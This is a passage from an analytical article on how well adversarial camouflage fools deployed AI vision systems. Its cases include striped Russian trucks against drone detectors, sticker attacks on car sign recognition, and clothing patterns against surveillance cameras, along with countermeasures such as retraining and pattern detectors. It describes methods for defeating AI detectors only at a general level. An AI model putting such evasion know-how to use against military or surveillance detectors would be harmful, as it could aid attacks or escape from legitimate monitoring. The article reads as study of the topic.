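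The overlay also had an advantage over paint. Software added it after the camera had recorded the scene, so it appeared at full strength in the images from every sensor. An infrared image depends largely on how warm each part of the vehicle is, so a designer who expects both infrared and visible-light cameras has to fit a heat pattern and a colour pattern on the same surface.

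## How has camouflage fared against deployed systems whose models are unknown?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers could run the target model and count its mistakes. Someone who uses camouflage against a deployed system usually can't do that, and the system's owner has little reason to publish its failures, so the evidence is weakest for the best-known recent cases.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

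In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of military trucks painted in bold black and white. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, an article on the military news site TWZ, identifies two makes of truck, Ural and KAMAZ, and at least two patterns, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns cover most of the truck's outer surface, including the wheels and tyres.

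The likely opponent is the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply vehicles far behind the front. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, an operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it by itself. Paint could stop the software from flagging the truck, or it could make the drone lose the truck on its final approach. One Russian blogger mentioned the final approach, but TWZ thinks the paint is meant to prevent flagging. TWZ's explanation seems more plausible, because once an operator has selected a truck, bold stripes may make it easier for the drone to follow than plain green would.

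Outside experts mostly think the stripes could work for a while. RFE/RL lists forest green paint and the letter Z as obvious cues for a detector trained on Russian vehicles. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told the broadcaster that patterns missing from the training data would certainly affect the detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the training images. However, in a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), one of the Russian bloggers says the stripes are unlikely to affect modern algorithms and can only be judged in combat.

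Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give details. It told *The Economist*, in an article Infobae carried in Spanish, that Ukraine was adapting faster. A Ukrainian officer named Kolesnyk said in United24 Media (2026) that the stripes would not stop his side from burning the trucks. These claims all come from one side in the war, which would be unlikely to admit that paint had defeated its drones.

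Neither side appears to have published a measurement of the effect. The closest available figure comes from the monitoring group Tochnyi, which used open sources to locate 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article based on a report in *The Telegraph*, reports the figure. It is not broken down by paint, and most of May had passed before the first photographs of stripes appeared.

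Even a breakdown would be hard to interpret without knowing how many trucks had stripes. Suppose 10% of them did, and there were 130 strikes in a month. About 13 strikes would hit striped trucks if the paint made no difference, and about seven if it halved the risk. Seven or fewer would happen by chance about one time in twenty, so a month's strikes would barely be enough to detect a halving. Striped trucks may also drive on different roads from plain ones, and Ukraine chooses which strike videos to release.

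### Tyres on aircraft and disguised warships

In August 2023, Russian bombers and strike aircraft began to appear with old tyres laid across their wings. TWZ suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare the view ahead with a stored picture. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

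Moore's remark is better evidence than anything said about the stripes, because it suggests someone had tried such pictures on several models. But she named no model, gave no error rate and did not say any weapon had missed. A seeker that matches pictures also works differently from a trained detector, so a problem for one may not affect the other.

Russia gave warships in the Black Sea unusual paint in the same period. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* describes dark areas, on one frigate over the bow and helicopter deck, that make a ship's length and shape harder to judge from above. According to the article, initial checks on some satellite images supported the idea, and software that identifies ships by length and shape may be easier to mislead than a human analyst. The article gives no figures for either point. The first ship reported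 with the scheme, the *Admiral Essen*, later lost some or all of it, for reasons that are not public.

### Unfamiliar paint and optimised patterns

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone used a surrogate model to compute the stripes or the position of the tyres. Both seem to rely on making the object look different from the training images or the stored picture.

Such paint is hard to tell from an optimised pattern by eye. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes optimised patterns that stay close to ordinary military camouflage. The method divides a surface into Voronoi cells, each containing the points nearest to one seed point, and fills them from a fixed palette of colours. The researchers applied the patterns digitally to clothing and tested transfer across four generations of the YOLO detector, from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. A soldier could wear such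 a pattern without attracting attention, and the conspicuous paint on the trucks may not be optimised.

Unfamiliar paint needs no surrogate, so it avoids the usual losses of transfer, but nothing in it pushes the network towards a particular mistake. In a controlled test of such paint, Norwegian researchers pasted a checkerboard onto frigates, and it failed with every classifier. The Russian stripes could still succeed, partly because they cover nearly the whole truck, while the checkerboard covered only a marked area of each ship. The Norwegian classifiers could also output only "military" or "civilian", and a checkerboard looks no more like a cruise ship than like a frigate. A drone's detector can fail to detect the truck at all.

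These differences don't guarantee success, however. The conspicuous DAS car texture hardly affected YOLOv3, even though YOLOv3 could also report nothing. It was trained on everyday photographs of cars in many colours, so it probably relied more on shape than on paint. A detector trained mainly on dark green trucks could rely much more on colour. The stripes' success may therefore depend on how varied the Ukrainian training images are, which outsiders do not know.

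### Road signs and production cars

The best evidence on how optimised patterns perform against secret commercial models comes from road signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, and optimised each on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

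Two of the cars recognised STOP signs and three recognised speed limit signs; one car recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The researchers drove towards each sign three times at 5 miles an hour, in sunshine on the roof of a car park. Every car recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unseen models.

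| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful runs on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

The published success rates did not even predict which attack would do best. FTE had the highest rate and had fooled a commercial car in its own paper, but it failed against all four cars here. Both successes involved STOP signs and the same car. In each case, the attack worked in all three tests when the stickers were optimised on one surrogate and in none of the three when they were optimised on the other. None of the attacks stopped that car from reading speed limit signs.

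With only three runs per combination, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate as high as 71%, and three successes with a rate as low as 29%. The overall result is firmer, since 28 combinations produced no successes in 84 runs. Poor reproduction of the attacks is also an unlikely explanation. The original code had not been released, but on the original surrogates the reproductions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published rates, and the reproduction of SIB did better than the original.

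Wang and colleagues think much of the failure may have arisen outside the neural network. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. They kept it there for at least a minute after the researchers hid the sign, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers must work throughout the approach. If the car had ten independent chances to detect the sign and the stickers worked 90% of the time, they would succeed in only 35% of approaches. When the researchers included this requirement in their measure of success, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

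But memory cannot explain all the results. All six attacks on STOP sign recognition failed against the only car without sign memory, while the car that two attacks fooled had sign memory. Poor transfer is the most likely reason the attacks failed on the car without it.

Camouflage would also have trouble against a drone that stores a truck's position after one detection or immediately shows the truck to an operator, because fooling the classifier afterward would not undo that detection.

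### Patterns against surveillance cameras

People who want to avoid automatic surveillance also face commercial models they cannot inspect. In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, an American security specialist, presented noRecognition at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The project generates patterns for clothing and car wraps. According to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he ran 31.7 million digital tests, and the clothing is claimed to confuse 11 computer vision models. Bitdefender, a security company, describes the generator as a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error.

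Swearingen says he has beaten every model he has tested, but is still looking for a single pattern that works on many models at once. We can learn little about transfer from the number of tests, because he used them to find out which patterns work.

He also tested a pattern on the road. With the media company Donut Media, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in it and drove past a Flock camera, a type that reads licence plates on American roads. "We proved it was effective," he said, as TechSpot reports, and Donut Media planned to release a video. His claim is based on one car and one camera, and he made it in the same week that he began raising money for the project. An independent test would need many passes with the pattern, with a random pattern and with the plain car. The plain car would show how often the camera makes mistakes without camouflage, which matters because *How Camouflage Confuses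 Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes dangerous inaccuracies in the ordinary use of these cameras.

### Retraining on captured patterns

An opponent who notices a new pattern can photograph it and retrain his model. Humphreys estimates that retraining takes thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint. A drone records that many frames within minutes, but most would show the same truck in the same light. The opponent therefore needs to see many trucks, and can learn the pattern sooner if an army uses it widely.

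Developers can also make training images themselves. TWZ points out that they can train models quickly in a digital environment. There they could give simulated trucks thousands of random paint schemes at no cost, without waiting for real examples. A detector trained on enough of these would probably have to rely on shape, so repainting a truck would do little to hide it. But TWZ leaves open how hard it would be to cope with an endless supply of patterns, and cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend a great deal of time on such problems for very little gain. Random schemes may also fail to prepare a detector for patterns optimised against it, which adversarial training is designed to handle.

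Retraining can cause new mistakes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned in the France 24 report that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. De Cubber similarly notes that a detector trained on military buses must not start to report school buses.

A designer can delay retraining by keeping his patterns secret. Swearingen leaves his strongest ones off the internet so that camera operators cannot train on them, and plans a different pattern for each buyer. Secrecy is harder for an army, because the opponent's drones photograph every truck they fly over.

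### Detecting the pattern itself

An opponent can also leave the vehicle detector as it is and train a second one to look for the camouflage. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, using ten patches from earlier research on hiding people and aircraft. He trained a detector on 1,667 satellite images with the patches pasted in and tested it on 1,029 others. It reached an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no missed objects and no false alarms. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, he argues that patches this easy to find are not much of a concern, even if they confuse the aircraft detector.

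However, the patch detector had seen the same ten patches in training, so he ran a harder test. He optimised 24 new patches to disguise cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone photographs, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38, but the patch detector found the patches with an average F1 of 0.68. On average, the camouflage was therefore 24% easier to detect than the undisguised vehicles.

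Averaging Van Etten's results by group gives an F1 of 0.75 for the ten patches used in training and 0.73 for twelve of the fourteen new ones. The detector evidently learned something general about the patches, though they all came from the same software and several differ only slightly. The other two new patches almost escaped detection, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. They were black and white, and Van Etten suggests that they differed too much from the coloured patches in the training set. This may be only part of the reason, because two of the ten training patches have "gray" in their names.

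Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better, but the patches themselves were easier to detect, so Van Etten recommends making them hard to detect first. The Russian stripes, by contrast, are conspicuous, and TWZ notes that Ukraine could train a drone to look for the pattern because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

How well a detector for the stripes would work depends on its false alarms, because Hornets also search roads that civilians use. Suppose a drone passes 10,000 civilian vehicles for every ten striped trucks, and its detector wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in a thousand. Even if it found every striped truck, half of its alarms would be false. Russia could cause more false alarms by painting stripes on wrecks or cheap dummies.

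### Other sensors and human review

Marijan says that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if the drones rely mainly on the thermal camera. TWZ agrees, especially for longer infrared wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, says much depends on how the drone combines its sensors, and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage. Black paint also warms up more than white in strong sun, so the stripes may be partly visible to a thermal camera.

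Radar is another way to identify ships despite their paint. Naval News reports that the company Satim used AI to tell classes of warship apart in radar satellite images of Sevastopol, even when the ships wore the new camouflage. The stated accuracy of over 90% seems to be the company's own figure. Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud. They suit ships in port better than moving trucks, which may be far away by the time anyone has analysed the image. They don't directly help a small attack drone that carries only a camera.

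The simplest safeguard against camouflage that fools a classifier is a human viewer. Brave1 says that a person authorises every strike. *Defense Express*, a Ukrainian publication quoted by Vesti.bg, expects the stripes to have little effect on a drone operator, who may not even notice them through a thermal camera. Bitdefender likewise points out that anyone watching the recording of Swearingen's wrapped car would still see a car.

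Human review corrects false alarms much better than it corrects misses. An operator who watches the video from one drone throughout its flight will probably notice a striped truck that the software has missed, but one who supervises several drones and looks only at what they flag may never see it. According to RFE/RL, the Hornet may allow this kind of supervision. *The Economist* reports that human pilots still fly most combat drones, but expects AI to take over more of the work as the number of drones grows, with Ukraine aiming to build 10 million in 2026. Paint that achieves little today could then become more useful, unless the detectors improve faster.

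### How fast each side can change

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Once the opponent has retrained his model, he thinks, the army can change the paint and the cycle starts again. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling pattern, which appeared soon after the zebra stripes, may be an early sign of this cycle. It could also be the work of another unit that preferred swirls.

Repainting one truck is probably quicker than retraining a detector, which RAND's researchers thought would take days to weeks. For a whole fleet, retraining may be quicker, because every truck has to be repainted while one retrained model can run on every drone. Each Hornet drone makes only one attack, so new software can also be delivered on the next batch of drones.

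The Ukrainian developers also have better information than the painters. They can collect images of striped trucks from their own footage and test whether a new detector finds them before they send it out. The painters can't test their patterns against the detector. If they wait for losses before repainting, they will usually be too late, and if they repaint on a fixed schedule, they will often replace a pattern that still works.

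Developers can also keep the old images in the training set when they retrain, so each new pattern adds variety. A detector trained on stripes, swirls and plain green should rely less on colour, and after a few rounds another random scheme may hardly affect it. The painter would then need an optimised pattern, and would again face the difficulty of transferring it to an unknown model.

Paint that stops working after a software update can still be worth its price. Marijan sees the stripes as part of a war of attrition, in which each side collects small advantages and makes the other waste resources. RFE/RL puts the reported price of a Hornet at $6,000. If a few litres of paint made even one Hornet fly past a loaded truck, the Russian unit would have gained more than it spent.
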